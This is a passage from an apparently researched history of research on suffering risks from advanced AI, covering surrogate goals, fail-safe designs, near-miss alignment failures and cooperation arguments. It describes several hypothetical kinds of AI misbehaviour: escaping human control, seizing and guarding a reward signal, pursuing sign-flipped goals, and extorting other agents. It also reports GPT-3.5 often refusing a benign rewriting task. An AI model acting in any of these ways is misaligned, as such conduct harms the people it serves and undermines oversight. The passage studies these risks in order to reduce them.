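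These biases would explain a mistake if people are making one, but they are not evidence that the future is worse than people think. Conversely, someone who thinks about torment every day, and whose career depends on it being likely, might become too pessimistic.

Althaus and Gloor's argument from the number of possible scenarios is more direct. An AI with no concern for suffering would need only one profitable activity that causes it, and critics who dismiss each proposed activity as far-fetched may overlook how the chances add up. If there are ten independent scenarios with a probability of 2 percent each, the probability that at least one happens is

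1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 0.18, or 18 percent.

People tend to underestimate the probability that at least one of several scenarios will occur. But the scenarios in this literature are not independent, since most require that digital minds can suffer. If the chance of that were 5 percent, the chance that at least one of the scenarios requiring it would occur could not exceed 5 percent, however many there were.

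Althaus and Gloor accept in a footnote that an indifferent AI might also create happiness by accident in various ways, but they give two reasons for still expecting the bad accidents to matter more. The first is that anyone who gives suffering at least some priority will weigh the bad accidents more heavily. The second is that what people value is complicated, so fewer arrangements of matter would count as very good than as very bad. They illustrate this with a Boltzmann brain, a brain that forms by chance out of random particles. Many people wouldn't much care whether such a brain enjoyed a few seconds of bliss, because the bliss would have no connection to anybody's life, but they might care a lot if it were in agony. A classical utilitarian would count both, though, so the second reason also depends on one's values.

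Althaus and Gloor had heard prominent effective altruists estimate the ratio of future happiness to suffering at a million to one. They think nobody knows enough about the future to justify such a number, and a simple calculation supports them. If someone is 99 percent sure of that ratio but gives a 1 percent chance to a future of the same size split equally between happiness and suffering, the ratio of expected happiness to expected suffering falls to about 200 to one. This is a strong argument against extreme optimism but not against ordinary optimism, since a classical utilitarian would still consider 200 to one very good.

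Finally, they argue that work on s-risks can do a lot of good. They accept that people who control the future and care about both happiness and suffering could probably increase happiness by more than they could reduce suffering. But creating a utopia without causing vast suffering requires getting nearly everything right, while avoiding the worst outcomes might require much less. Very few people had worked on this, so the easiest improvements were probably still available. FRI was the only organization that made s-risks its main focus, although MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute had also done useful work.

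The comparison with utopia makes work on s-risks look somewhat more promising than it should. Preventing extinction also means avoiding one kind of bad outcome, and Althaus and Gloor don't show that s-risks are easier to avoid than extinction. Neglect is also mixed evidence for working on s-risks, because people may leave a problem alone when they can't see how to make progress on it.

Althaus and Gloor suggest that readers unsure of their moral views use a "moral parliament", in which each view gets votes according to how plausible the reader finds it. Reducing suffering would get many votes even from someone who doubts that it matters most. They ask people who do put suffering first to compromise with those who want a cosmic future, and not to fight efforts to ensure humanity's survival.

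### Daniel's talk in Boston

Daniel spoke for FRI at EA Global, a conference for effective altruists, in Boston in June 2017. According to Timelines, a video of the talk was posted on 18 June and the notes on 20 June. FRI launched a new blog the same week.

He opened with a story from the television series *Black Mirror*. Matt's job is to persuade digital copies of people to run their owners' smart homes. When a copy called Greta refuses, he speeds up her experience of time so that she endures months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. He does this only to make her obey, not because he enjoys her suffering. It would take an enormous number of copies suffering like Greta to make this an s-risk.

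Daniel then placed s-risks on Bostrom's chart, which sorts risks by scope and severity. According to the notes on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website, a fatal car crash is terrible for one person, and being tortured for the rest of one's life is worse. Extinction affects every future generation and removes everything of value, while an s-risk could affect sentient life throughout the universe and would add something worse than nothing. He therefore called s-risks "the worst existential risks", though he warned the audience that this alone did not make them the top priority.

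Daniel thought malice made up only a tiny part of the danger, though he expected some listeners to think that only an evil person or machine would fill the universe with suffering. He agreed that such malice is very unlikely. But suffering might also come about without bad intent. The first sentient AIs might be "voiceless", unable to communicate in written language, and people could make huge numbers of them suffer without noticing. Suffering might also be used strategically. Agents who compete for resources may hurt or threaten one another even if all of them dislike suffering. He pointed out that few wars or factory farms exist because somebody wants suffering for its own sake. Baumann later grouped strategic threats with sadism, since both involve intent to harm, but Daniel's division makes it clearer that decent motives are not enough to prevent such threats.

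Daniel claimed that s-risks are "not much more unlikely" than extinction caused by AI. S-risks require artificial sentience and superintelligent AI, and he argued that people who worry about AI already take both seriously. Most theories in the philosophy of mind allow for artificial sentience in principle, and researchers had published a roadmap for brain emulation.

But two risks can depend on the same technologies and have very different probabilities. To kill everyone, an AI has to escape human control. To cause an s-risk as well, it must also create a great many minds that can suffer. If an AI catastrophe had a probability of 10 percent, and the AI then had a 10 percent chance of creating those minds, the probability of an s-risk by this route would be 1 percent. S-risks can also arise under human control, which raises their total probability, but Daniel gave no figures for any of these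 probabilities.

Daniel insisted that the argument was "not Pascal's wager", the argument that one should obey God's commands because hell would be infinitely bad, however unlikely it is that God exists. He said that worries about s-risks rest on scientific theories and knowledge of the world, not on one arbitrarily chosen collection of ancient books. The distinction is fair as long as the evidence makes the probability of s-risks more than negligible.

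Daniel thought that some work on AI safety and AI policy already reduced s-risks, but that not all work against extinction did. Building shelters or preventing a deadly pandemic makes it more likely that humans survive but does little to change what happens afterwards. Conversely, in what he called a toy example, if every superintelligent AI shut down after 1,000 years, this would hardly help against extinction but would prevent s-risks that last longer than that. He also recommended more international cooperation, which might prevent conflicts.

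Some listeners would probably find the subject too weird to attract funding. Daniel reminded them that ten years earlier nearly everyone had ridiculed or misrepresented worries about superintelligent AI, and that Bill Gates had since endorsed a book on it. The organizers' summary in the talk's transcript, *Why S-risks are the worst existential risks, and how to prevent them*, presents work on s-risks as a complement to work against extinction. Daniel expected some people in the movement to keep working mainly on s-risks and others mainly on extinction.

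### The response on LessWrong

Daniel's notes drew about a hundred comments on LessWrong, which was the main meeting place for people interested in AI risk. One regular called the notes the most important thing he had read on the site in a long time. He thought an s-risk could be a million times worse than extinction without being a million times less likely, and asked why everybody shouldn't work on s-risks.

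He pictured all possible superintelligences as a landscape. Most lie on a flat plain, where everyone dies without much suffering. A benevolent AI is a tall, thin peak, surrounded by a pit of almost benevolent AIs that lies far below the plain. He wrote that he would prefer the plain if an attempt to climb the peak was more likely to end in the pit. Tomasik had already raised a similar worry about AIs whose goals are almost right.

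Paul Christiano doubted the numbers, guessing that s-risks were about 100 times less likely than the alternatives and that the available work on them was perhaps 10 times less effective. If both guesses are right, an s-risk would have to be about 1,000 times as bad to deserve equal effort. He agreed that someone who thought an s-risk was a million times as bad should put s-risks first.

But he thought people unsure about ethics could easily arrive at such ratios by mistake. Suppose you give equal credence to two moral theories. The first gives an s-risk a badness of 1,000,000 and extinction a badness of 1. The second gives both a badness of 1,000,000. The average of the two ratios is about 500,000, which makes extinction look trivial. But the expected badness of extinction is (1 + 1,000,000)/2, or about 500,000, so the s-risk is only about twice as bad. The result depends on how you put moral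 theories on a common scale, and there is no agreed way to do that.

Carl Shulman questioned whether pain is easier to produce than happiness. He agreed that it is easier today, because torture takes few resources and animals evolved to resist shortcuts to pleasure. But he thought engineers with full control over a nervous system could create pleasures that people would trade roughly one-for-one against the worst pains.

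Other readers disagreed about whether any of this was new. One had assumed that s-risks had always been part of conventional wisdom on the site. Sotala recalled that people thought everyone would probably die if AI went wrong, and said he had never seen anyone argue that s-risks were a particularly plausible or important category.

The discussion also suggests why the talk succeeded where an essay had not. Gloor said that he and Althaus had deliberately made their essay balanced and avoided very strong claims, and he regretted that it had failed to get the point across. The enthusiastic reader had seen similar articles before, but the talk was the first to shake him. Another reader found the name catchy for anyone who already knew "x-risk" and thought that earlier posts had obscured the same idea with odd technical words. One commenter, however, ridiculed Daniel's remark that s-risks are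 "roughly as severe as factory farming". Daniel had been referring to how badly each individual fares, and had gone on to say that the scope would be larger.

### Superintelligence as a cause or a cure

Sotala and Gloor's article gave academics a text on s-risks that they could cite. Sotala and Gloor submitted it at the end of August 2017 and thanked two anonymous reviewers. Parts of it came from Gloor's 2016 paper on AI safety for FRI.

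Sotala and Gloor start from the everyday idea that some fates are worse than death. In a survey of seriously ill hospital patients by Rubin, Buehler and Halpern, most rated incontinence, dependence on a feeding tube and being unable to get out of bed as worse than dying. Sotala and Gloor think whole civilizations could also have fates worse than death. Bostrom had included a "hellish" level of severity in a 2013 chart but gave no examples of it, and they set out to supply some.

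They distinguish three kinds of outcome:

| Outcome | What it means |
|---|---|
| Astronomical suffering | At some time, a fraction of the population suffers so horribly that the total far exceeds all suffering in Earth's history |
| Net suffering | At some time, more people have mostly unhappy lives than mostly happy ones |
| Pan-generational net suffering | Mostly unhappy lives outnumber mostly happy ones among all the people who will ever live |

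If one percent of a civilization of 10^20 people lived hellish lives, the 10^18 victims would make this an astronomical suffering outcome, but not a net suffering outcome. The last two categories count lives and ignore how intense the happiness or misery is. A future in which 51 percent were mildly content and 49 percent lived in agony would not count as net suffering under this definition, though many people would think it worse than an empty world.

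A superintelligence could prevent almost any of these outcomes if it became a singleton, meaning that nobody could overrule it. Sotala and Gloor think that without a singleton, competition might produce a world that nobody wants. They cite Bostrom's scenario of digital workers who do nothing but work. Happy minds may not be the most productive, and if anxious ones did better, employers who insisted on happy workers would lose to those who did not. People could also use new technology to be cruel. For example, players of a vast online game might each fight thousands of sentient characters that existed only for the players to hurt.

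The article also presents reasons for hope. Ben West had argued that people are mostly "not evil, just lazy". He said they keep factory farms because these are an efficient way to produce meat, and would abandon them if growing meat from cells became cheaper. Shulman had argued in 2012 that even a slight preference for kindness might lead a civilization to create more intense pleasure than intense pain. Sotala and Gloor accept that this makes net suffering less likely. But if people can manufacture intense suffering, someone may do so to extort concessions from those who care. An astronomical amount of suffering could then exist alongside the pleasure.

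They describe three ways a badly designed superintelligence could itself cause suffering. One is that it might build workers or subprograms that feel pain. They draw on the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's theory that negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as escape, while positive ones encourage play and exploration, through which people develop skills and friendships. A superintelligence that wanted obedient workers would find fear useful but might have little use for joy. This is speculative, since nobody knows whether artificial workers would need either kind of emotion.

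An AI might also run simulations of sentient beings to study human psychology or the evolution of life, and mistreat those beings or delete them afterwards. Bostrom called this "mind crime". Sotala and Gloor add that an AI might follow its instructions and still allow cruelty. If its creators told it to give every living human a galaxy and never interfere, some of the owners would almost certainly be sadists, and the AI would not stop them.

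Finally, the AI might get human values nearly right, which Bostrom called "flawed realization". Some doctors in Victorian London opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might cause improper sexual dreams. An AI that learned its values from people like them might give propriety more weight than a great deal of pain. Even a classical utilitarian AI could be dangerous. Sotala and Gloor cite Bostrom's estimate that 10^14 potential lives are lost for each second of delay in colonizing space. An AI that acted on this estimate might send out robots that suffer, if designing painless ones would take longer.

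They first recommend ordinary alignment research, because most people don't want suffering on this scale and an AI that shared most people's values would try to prevent it. Avoiding arms races between AI developers would help for the same reason. This advice is in some tension with their warning about flawed realization, since research that makes an AI's goals nearly right could produce the failures they fear most. They therefore also recommend fail-safe measures in case control fails, and designs that a small error could not turn into a suffering maximizer. If an AI contains a complete description V of what humans value, one misplaced minus sign could make it pursue −V. Yudkowsky had suggested never giving an AI such a description.

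They also want research on the game theory of extortion and on which biological or computational processes produce suffering. Knowing which processes do so would show whether suffering subroutines are likely to be common, because the simpler the programs that can suffer, the more likely an indifferent AI is to create them.

### From opposing colonization to preventing the worst

In his essay on space colonization, Tomasik mainly asked whether spreading into space would increase suffering. To answer, he had to guess who would control the future, what they would build, and whether aliens would colonize space if humans didn't. Answering "yes" put him at odds with people who wanted humanity to have a great future, though he advised against fighting them. Daniel, Althaus and Gloor, and Sotala instead asked which of the worst outcomes people could prevent, which someone can work on without deciding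 whether colonization is good.

Suppose that colonization would bring 100 units of happiness, with a 10 percent chance of also bringing 50 units of suffering, so that expected suffering is 5 units. Anna counts happiness and suffering equally, while Ben gives a unit of suffering 100 times the weight. Colonization is then worth 100 − 5 = 95 to Anna and 100 − 500 = −400 to Ben. They disagree about whether to colonize, but both would favor halving the chance of the bad outcome. Expected suffering would fall to 2.5 units, a gain of 2.5 for Anna and 250 for Ben.

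Sotala and Gloor wanted people with different values to concentrate on cases like this. They recommended a joint search for measures that reduce either s-risks or extinction risk without increasing the other, and for measures that reduce both.

People can agree that something is good without ranking it first. Anna would value a three-percentage-point increase in the chance of survival at 2.85, slightly more than she would value halving the risk of suffering, while Ben would value the same increase at −12. As Sotala and Gloor acknowledge, people with different values will still disagree about whether to take a measure that helps with one risk and worsens the other.

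Despite its new name, the approach also continued much of Tomasik's work. He had already recommended compromise, and his essay on AI had proposed safety measures aimed at suffering. Most of the scenarios came from him or from Bostrom. But a classical utilitarian could now accept the case for reducing s-risks even if they rejected Tomasik's estimate about colonization or thought that happiness would outweigh the suffering.

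## The first proposals for reducing s-risks, 2016 to 2018

Between 2016 and 2018, a few people at or close to FRI proposed ways to reduce s-risks. Lukas Gloor looked for ways to limit the damage if AI alignment fails. Tobias Baumann described a way to draw threats away from anything that matters, and Caspar Oesterheld argued for cooperating with beings too far away to ever contact. Others hoped to persuade people to care about more kinds of minds.

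### Making failure less bad

FRI had spent much of its early effort on the question Tomasik ranked highest, whether controlled or uncontrolled AI would cause more suffering. Gloor (2016), in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, concluded that FRI had focused too much on this question. AI safety includes many kinds of work, and one can look for those that reduce suffering without first judging the whole field.

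Gloor began by listing what has to go right to reach a utopia. The right people have to build the first superintelligence. They need a good description of their values and a way to give the AI those values, and they may also need the correct theory of rational decisions. Gloor thought avoiding the worst outcomes would be much easier, so he recommended "fail-safe" measures, an idea he credited to Tomasik.

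Leaving aside the s-risks that could arise under human control, one can write

chance of an s-risk = chance that control fails × chance that a failure causes vast suffering.

To use invented figures, if control of an AI had a 20 percent chance of failing and 5 percent of failures caused vast suffering, the chance of an s-risk would be 1 percent. Ordinary alignment research is meant to reduce the 20 percent, and fail-safe measures are meant to reduce the 5 percent. Halving either number would lower the chance of an s-risk to 0.5 percent.

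But halving the 20 percent would also prevent many disasters that involve little suffering, including human extinction. Fail-safe measures are the better investment only if they are much cheaper, or for someone who cares mostly about suffering. Gloor expected them to be cheaper because the goal is less ambitious and hardly anyone was working on it, but he gave no estimate of the cost. He originally suggested in his subtitle that such measures "might be our top intervention", but a later edition is only "in favor of" them.

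One of Gloor's measures is a backup goal. If an AI's main goal fails certain safety tests, the AI switches to a simpler goal that is less likely to end badly. Gloor thought it would be difficult to get people with different values to agree on the tests, and to make the switch happen in the right circumstances. A test that could not recognize misery in an unfamiliar kind of mind would not trigger the backup when such minds suffered, while an oversensitive test might trigger it unnecessarily and lose a good future.

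Gloor also proposed "dummy goals" for researchers who don't expect their experiments to be dangerous. A dummy goal would be easy to program, interesting enough to measure an AI's progress, and tolerable in its outcome if the AI unexpectedly became superintelligent. He admitted that it would be hard to interest developers who took no precautions. The proposal also assumes that researchers write down a goal for their AI. Developers of today's language models instead train them on enormous amounts of text and then reward the answers they like, so there is no obvious place to insert a dummy goal.

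Another approach is to work on the kinds of AI whose failures would be worst. Like Tomasik, Gloor thought that an AI with an easily satisfied goal, such as protecting a single paperclip, could spare more resources for research and simulations than one whose goal was to make as many paperclips as possible.

He thought reinforcement learners might be just as easily satisfied. A clever enough one might seize control of its reward signal, set it to the maximum, and use all its other resources to protect the signal. He therefore suggested that safety work on reinforcement learning could be especially valuable, but warned that it must not speed up AI development.

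Baumann took up the programme under the name "worst-case AI safety", which he was already using in 2017. He credits Gloor with the suggestion in *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety*, which lists areas for research because the idea was still mostly theoretical.

### Near misses

Gloor's paper also develops Tomasik's worry about AIs whose goals are almost right. In one of his scenarios, an AI fills the universe with human-like beings, but a programming mistake leads it to create miserable conditions for them. In another, the AI cares about sentient beings in the right way but has faulty assumptions about probability or decision theory, so it acts in harmful ways that nobody predicted.

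The formula above shows why this worried people who wanted safer AI. Suppose alignment research cuts the chance of losing control from 20 to 10 percent, but a larger share of the remaining failures are near misses, so the proportion that cause vast suffering rises from 5 to 15 percent. The chance of an s-risk then rises from 1 to 1.5 percent, even though the research made losing control less likely. Nobody knows whether the real numbers are close to these.

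Gloor wanted researchers to solve the problems behind the worst near misses first, so that later progress in alignment would be less likely to produce them. They could compare ways of giving an AI its values by how bad the outcome would be if each failed. For example, an explicit list of goals might fail worse than an instruction to work out what people would want after long reflection. He left open which approaches would fail least badly and whether it would help to make AIs "corrigible", meaning willing to let people correct them or switch them off.

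The simplest near miss is a misplaced minus sign in the AI's goals. The AI safety researcher Robert Miles asked whether any goal would lead to good outcomes when an AI maximized it and avoid bad ones when an AI minimized it. Baumann's post *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* quotes an answer from Stuart Armstrong, another researcher in the field. Choose two excellent outcomes, B1 and B2, and let

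U(B1) = 1, U(B2) = −1, and U = 0 for everything else.

An AI that maximizes U tries to bring about B1, and one that minimizes U tries to bring about B2, so the wrong sign does no harm. Armstrong noted that this depends on assumptions about which gambles between outcomes are possible. The designers would also have to describe two excellent worlds correctly, which is most of the difficulty of alignment. And if the AI could reach neither world, it would be indifferent between an empty universe and one full of torment, since both score 0.

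Near-miss research still has supporters. The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2023 guide lists designing AI to make near misses less likely as one of the most robust targeted ways to reduce s-risks.

### Surrogate goals

Fail-safe measures are for AIs that go wrong, but even an AI that works as intended could face another agent that threatens to hurt the people it serves. If the AI refuses to give in, the other agent may carry out the threat. A surrogate goal is an extra goal given to an agent so that others will direct threats at that goal instead of at what the agent really values.

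According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea of surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, Baumann coined the term in a blog post in 2017, and Yudkowsky independently thought of something similar. Baumann's post must predate 2018, because it won $2,000 in a competition that closed on 31 December 2017. Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018) reported the results in *Announcement AI alignment prize winners and next round*. People sometimes date the post to February 2018, which is the date of the copy on FRI's blog.

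In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines that Bob threatens to kill Alice unless she gives him money. Alice changes her goals so that she also cares intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob can then threaten to make the sphere instead. If Alice refuses and he carries out this threat, he produces a useless metal sphere and she stays alive.

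As an illustration, suppose that a threat against Alice's original goal causes 10 units of real suffering if Bob carries it out, while a threat against the surrogate causes 0. Alice gives in to 60 percent of threats, and Bob carries out half of those she refuses, which is 0.4 × 0.5 = 20 percent of them all. The expected suffering per threat is

- without the surrogate goal, 0.2 × 10 = 2;
- with the surrogate goal, 0.2 × 0 = 0.

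Alice still hands over her money 60 percent of the time, and Baumann accepts this. A surrogate goal only removes the harm from threats that are carried out. It does not stop extortion or keep resources from reaching malicious agents.

For this to work, Bob must be willing to threaten the surrogate instead. If he still threatens Alice's life a quarter of the time, the expected suffering is 0.5 instead of 0. Alice must also give in no more often than before. If she started giving in to 80 percent of threats, Bob would earn more from each one and have a reason to make more. If she gave in less often to threats against the sphere, he would do better to threaten her life again.

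Baumann therefore wants the change to leave threats exactly as attractive as before. Alice could try something tougher, such as vowing never to give in, but Bob might then punish her to discourage such vows. He would target her original goal, because that is all she cares about before the change. A surrogate goal that leaves Bob no worse off gives him no reason to punish her.

Choosing a suitable surrogate goal is hard. It should rarely come up in ordinary life, or Alice will waste effort on it. A single threat should not be able to target both goals, so "prevent murder" would be useless as a surrogate for staying alive. The surrogate goal should also have no upper limit. If Alice minded larger spheres more, a threatener who wanted to raise the stakes could threaten to make a larger sphere instead of adding a death threat. Mining technology might also one day make platinum spheres so cheap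 that threatening Alice became more profitable than before.

A threat to kill Alice also puts pressure on her relatives, which complicates matters further. If each family member adopts a different surrogate goal, Bob may prefer the death threat after all, because it works on the whole family at once. Baumann thinks agents would need a shared scheme in which similar goals get similar surrogates. He doesn't know how they would agree on one, or what would stop some of them from choosing a different surrogate to avoid being threatened.

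Baumann, in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* (2018), adds two obstacles. First, Bob may know things that Alice doesn't, such as the resources he would need to carry out each threat. To be reasonably sure that he prefers to threaten the surrogate, she has to make it a slightly better target, and then she loses more to extortion. Second, people judge what others value by watching what they do. Bob can see that Alice values her life because she looks both ways before crossing the road. But there are no platinum spheres for her to act against, so her behavior doesn't show him that she cares about preventing them. She could prove her sincerity by spending money on preventing them, but that would be the kind of waste she wanted to avoid. Baumann hopes that developers could build AIs whose goals anyone can inspect.

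Yudkowsky objected that an agent with a surrogate goal would not want to keep it. Once Alice cares about the sphere, threats to make one frighten her as much as death threats did before. She then has a reason to delete the goal or to protect it with a second surrogate. Baumann replied that she could commit herself never to change her goals again. One commenter on his post warned that an agent bound by such a rule might find a way around it, and might even destroy itself to escape the threats. Another possibility is to build an agent that keeps its original goals but follows a fixed policy of treating threats to make a sphere as seriously as threats to its life. This looks like the better answer because the agent never comes to care about the sphere for its own sake.

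For more than eight years, nobody seems to have published an experiment on surrogate goals. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), who knew of no earlier one, described theirs in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. They tried to make language models respond to a threat to burn money exactly as the models would to a threat of real harm that cost the threatener the same amount. In one of their 101 scenarios, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy an advertisement. In the ordinary version it threatens to spread damaging rumours about him, and in the surrogate version it threatens to burn its own money.

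The simplest method was to explain surrogate goals to the model and ask it to adopt one. In a second method, the model first checked whether a text contained a surrogate threat, then rewrote that threat as an ordinary one, and finally answered the rewritten text without access to the original. A third method was to train GPT-3.5 on examples of the desired answers.

Training matched the original behaviour most closely, the three-step method did almost as well, and the simple request did much worse. The three-step method had the fewest side effects. In situations where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' choices by at most about 1 to 5 percent, compared with about 9 percent for the trained model. But GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite the threats and gave usable answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

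These results concern only the target of a threat. The threats were written texts, so the experiment couldn't show whether a real opponent would believe in the surrogate goal and aim at it. The models could only give in or refuse, whereas a real target might also call the police or run its own advertisements. Oesterheld and colleagues also had to tell the models not to give in to pointless threats, because even strong models often gave in to these as readily as to serious threats. The experiment shows that developers can produce the target's half of what Baumann described in a simple setting, with models that are now several generations old, but whether a threatener would find the surrogate goal credible remains untested.

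The idea also led to a more general theory of "safe Pareto improvements", ways of instructing an agent that leave everyone at least as well off.

### Cooperating with agents one can never meet

Tomasik had advised suffering reducers to compromise with people who have other values. Oesterheld extended the advice to cover compromise with other civilizations, including ones too far away ever to exchange signals with us. He had in mind suffering that distant agents could relieve with little effort but ignore because they care about other things.

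Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* starts with a game adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who cannot communicate each choose to cooperate or defect. A player who cooperates gives every other player $2, and a player who defects gets $5. If all of them cooperate, each receives 19 × $2 = $38. If all of them defect, each receives $5. But a player gets $5 more by defecting whatever the others do, so defecting is the rational choice under standard game theory.

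Now suppose that the organizer chose the players because they think alike about strange problems of this kind. A player who decides to cooperate then has reason to expect that the others are deciding the same, although she does not cause them to. Hofstadter called cooperation on these grounds "superrationality". A little algebra shows how alike the players must be. Let p be the chance that any other player cooperates if she does, and q the chance if she defects. She expects $38 × p from cooperating and $5 + $38 × q from defecting, so she should cooperate if

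p − q > 5/38, or about 13 percentage points.

On Earth this rarely matters, because we usually have better evidence than our own choices about what other people will do. Oesterheld combined the argument with the idea that the universe is enormous, or that there are many universes. Somewhere, agents with different values are probably thinking about the same problem. We know nothing else about what they will decide, so our own decision is relatively good evidence about theirs.

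He imagines someone who cares only about suffering and has already reduced it to a very low level where she lives. She can produce one more unit of value by her own standards, or 100 units for agents elsewhere who want happy, creative societies. In another world, someone who cares about art has run out of ways to make life more interesting, but is surrounded by wars and animal suffering that she could easily reduce. If they reason alike, both do better if each helps with what the other values. If the art lover's help would be worth 100 units to the suffering reducer, the suffering reducer should give up her one unit if doing so raises the probability of that help by more than one percentage point.

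Oesterheld concluded that cooperators should all maximize the same weighted sum of everyone's goals, even if they get nothing back from the particular agents they help. In his August 2017 summary, he wrote that in practice this means promoting ordinary cooperation, moral pluralism and moral reflection, and making sure that our more intelligent descendants cooperate in this way. He considered it perhaps most important that future superintelligent AIs reason correctly about decision theory.

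The argument is open to several objections. Someone who thinks a rational choice depends only on what it causes will defect even against people who think as she does, and will see no reason to cooperate with agents she cannot affect. Someone else may accept superrationality between near-copies but doubt that her decisions reveal much about an alien's. The organizer of Hofstadter's game tells the players that they are similar, but we have no such information about agents in other galaxies. Those who have considered Oesterheld's argument at all may be a tiny and unusual minority.

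The argument also requires that distant agents care about what happens in our part of the universe, and that we know roughly what they want. Oesterheld thinks the study of biological and cultural evolution can provide at least weak evidence about their values. But if we guess those values wrong, someone trying to reduce suffering will have given up some of her own work for nothing. She could never find out, because the argument assumes that she can't receive any information from the agents she hoped to influence.

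Researchers now call the idea "evidential cooperation in large worlds". Anyone can act on it today, so in a sense it needs no further development, but no one can measure whether it works. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* lists work on it as recent as 2025, although the centre no longer counts it among its research priorities.

### Moral circle expansion

Some s-risks could come about because powerful people don't think the victims matter. Gloor had listed this as one way a perfectly controlled AI could go wrong. If its designers cared only about humans, it might ignore suffering subroutines or the animals in a simulation of evolution. One response is moral circle expansion, or persuading people to extend their concern to more kinds of beings before they build such an AI. In Gloor's paper, this includes opposing prejudice against other species and against minds that run on different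 materials from ours.

Advocacy for wider moral concern was the only one of these proposals with a long practical history, as people had campaigned for animals for generations. In February 2018 Jacy Reese, a co-founder of the Sentience Institute, argued in an essay on the EA Forum that altruists should prioritize this advocacy over alignment work intended to prevent extinction. He reasoned that humanity's survival may not be worth much if humanity excludes most sentient beings from its concern.

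Magnus Vinding replied to such hopes later that year in the essay *Moral Circle Expansion Might Increase Future Suffering*. He strongly supported concern for all sentient beings. But he argued that many moral views consider it good to create more beings who matter morally, as long as their lives are good enough on the whole, and that such views can permit a great deal of suffering. Tomasik had made a similar point earlier.

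A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a civilization without sympathy for digital minds creates 10^20 of them to do its work, and one in a thousand is miserable. That makes 10^17 miserable minds. A more sympathetic civilization treats them better, so only one in ten thousand is miserable, but it also creates a hundred times as many because it thinks their lives are worth living. It has 10^22 minds, of which 10^18 are miserable. That is ten times as many as in the first civilization, even though each mind is only a tenth as likely to be miserable.

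Other proposals from these years suggest further dangers. One is that designers who care about digital minds are more likely to build an AI that produces a near miss. Sotala and Gloor had also noted that extortion works on those who care about the potential victims, and someone who cares about more beings can be threatened with harm to more of them.

None of this shows that moral circle expansion does more harm than good. Vinding's objection applies to a civilization that wants large populations, and is much weaker if people think preventing misery is more important than creating happy lives. He therefore wanted advocates to promote special concern for suffering along with a wider moral circle. But special concern for suffering is more controversial than a wider moral circle. A classical utilitarian can support kindness to digital minds, but has no reason to support the view that their happiness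 matters less than their suffering.

Campaigners can measure whether people eat less meat or support a new law, but not yet whether such changes will last until people create digital minds, or whether sympathy for chickens will extend to those minds.

### Gloor's ranking of 2018

In early 2018, Gloor compared several of these options with better-known causes in the essay *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*. He calls a value system "downside-focused" if, given what we know about the world, it mainly recommends making bad outcomes less likely. The term covers suffering-focused ethics and also views that give great weight to other evils, such as violated preferences.

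Gloor thought people with such values should put reducing s-risks first. He thought alignment research was probably good, though its effects could vary widely, and would be even better if researchers took precautions against outcomes such as near misses. He thought reducing extinction risk in general was unlikely to be good by these standards, because survival makes space colonization possible and most futures with colonization contain some suffering. He still wanted downside-focused altruists to cooperate with people working to prevent extinction.

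The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide cites the essay as a source for the usual three-part case for working on s-risks. The premises are longtermism, a strong moral reason to prevent intense suffering, and the claim that the best way to reduce future suffering is to avoid the worst plausible futures instead of making typical ones slightly better. Suppose one future in a hundred contains 10,000 units of suffering and each of the others contains 10. The worst future contributes 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 units to the expected total, and the others together contribute 0.99 × 10 = 9.9, so the worst future accounts for about 91 percent of expected suffering. If it contained only 100 units, its share would fall to about 9 percent, and it would make more sense to improve typical futures.

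Gloor's order of priorities did not depend on having a finished method for reducing s-risks, and at the time there was none:

| Proposal | Kind of proposal | State at the end of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Backup goals and dummy goals | Outlines of technical designs | Untried |
| Avoiding near misses | Call for research | Questions listed, few answers |
| Surrogate goals | Technical design | Untried, with known obstacles |
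| Multiverse-wide cooperation | Argument about how to act | Usable by anyone, but impossible to check |
| Moral circle expansion | Advocacy | In use for animals, with unknown effects on the far future |

Someone who accepted the ranking in 2018 and wanted to help would therefore mostly have had to do research or fund it.

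## From one institute to several research programmes, 2019 to 2026

After 2018, the few people who had worked at or near FRI began to work on different problems. FRI became the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) and turned mainly to conflict between powerful AI systems. Baumann and Vinding worked on moral philosophy and politics at the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS). The Cooperative AI Foundation, which also supports technical work on AI conflict, later helped fund some of CLR's experiments.

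CLR's main programme grew out of a research agenda by Jesse Clifton. The version on LessWrong carries the name of the Effective Altruism Foundation, the parent organization of FRI, which had been renamed CLR by the end of 2021. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Clifton asked how to prevent catastrophic failures of cooperation once AI has changed the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Such failures include wars, carried-out threats and long-lasting deadlocks. Daniel had already warned that strategic conflict could cause vast suffering, and Clifton thought the losses might grow with the power of the parties.

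### Why capable agents might fail to bargain

Clifton considers why very intelligent agents might fight even though fighting is wasteful. In an example he takes from the political scientist Robert Powell, two countries dispute a territory worth 100 to each of them. The first would win a war with a probability of 60 percent, and each side would suffer losses of 20 in a war. Fighting is then worth 60 − 20 = 40 to the first country and 40 − 20 = 20 to the second, so both would do better to divide the territory 60 to 40. If it cannot be divided, they could run a war simulator that they both trust and give the territory to the simulated winner, which would spare each of them the losses of 20. Clifton concludes that indivisible prizes are not a good explanation of war between rational agents. He finds private information and lack of commitment more plausible.

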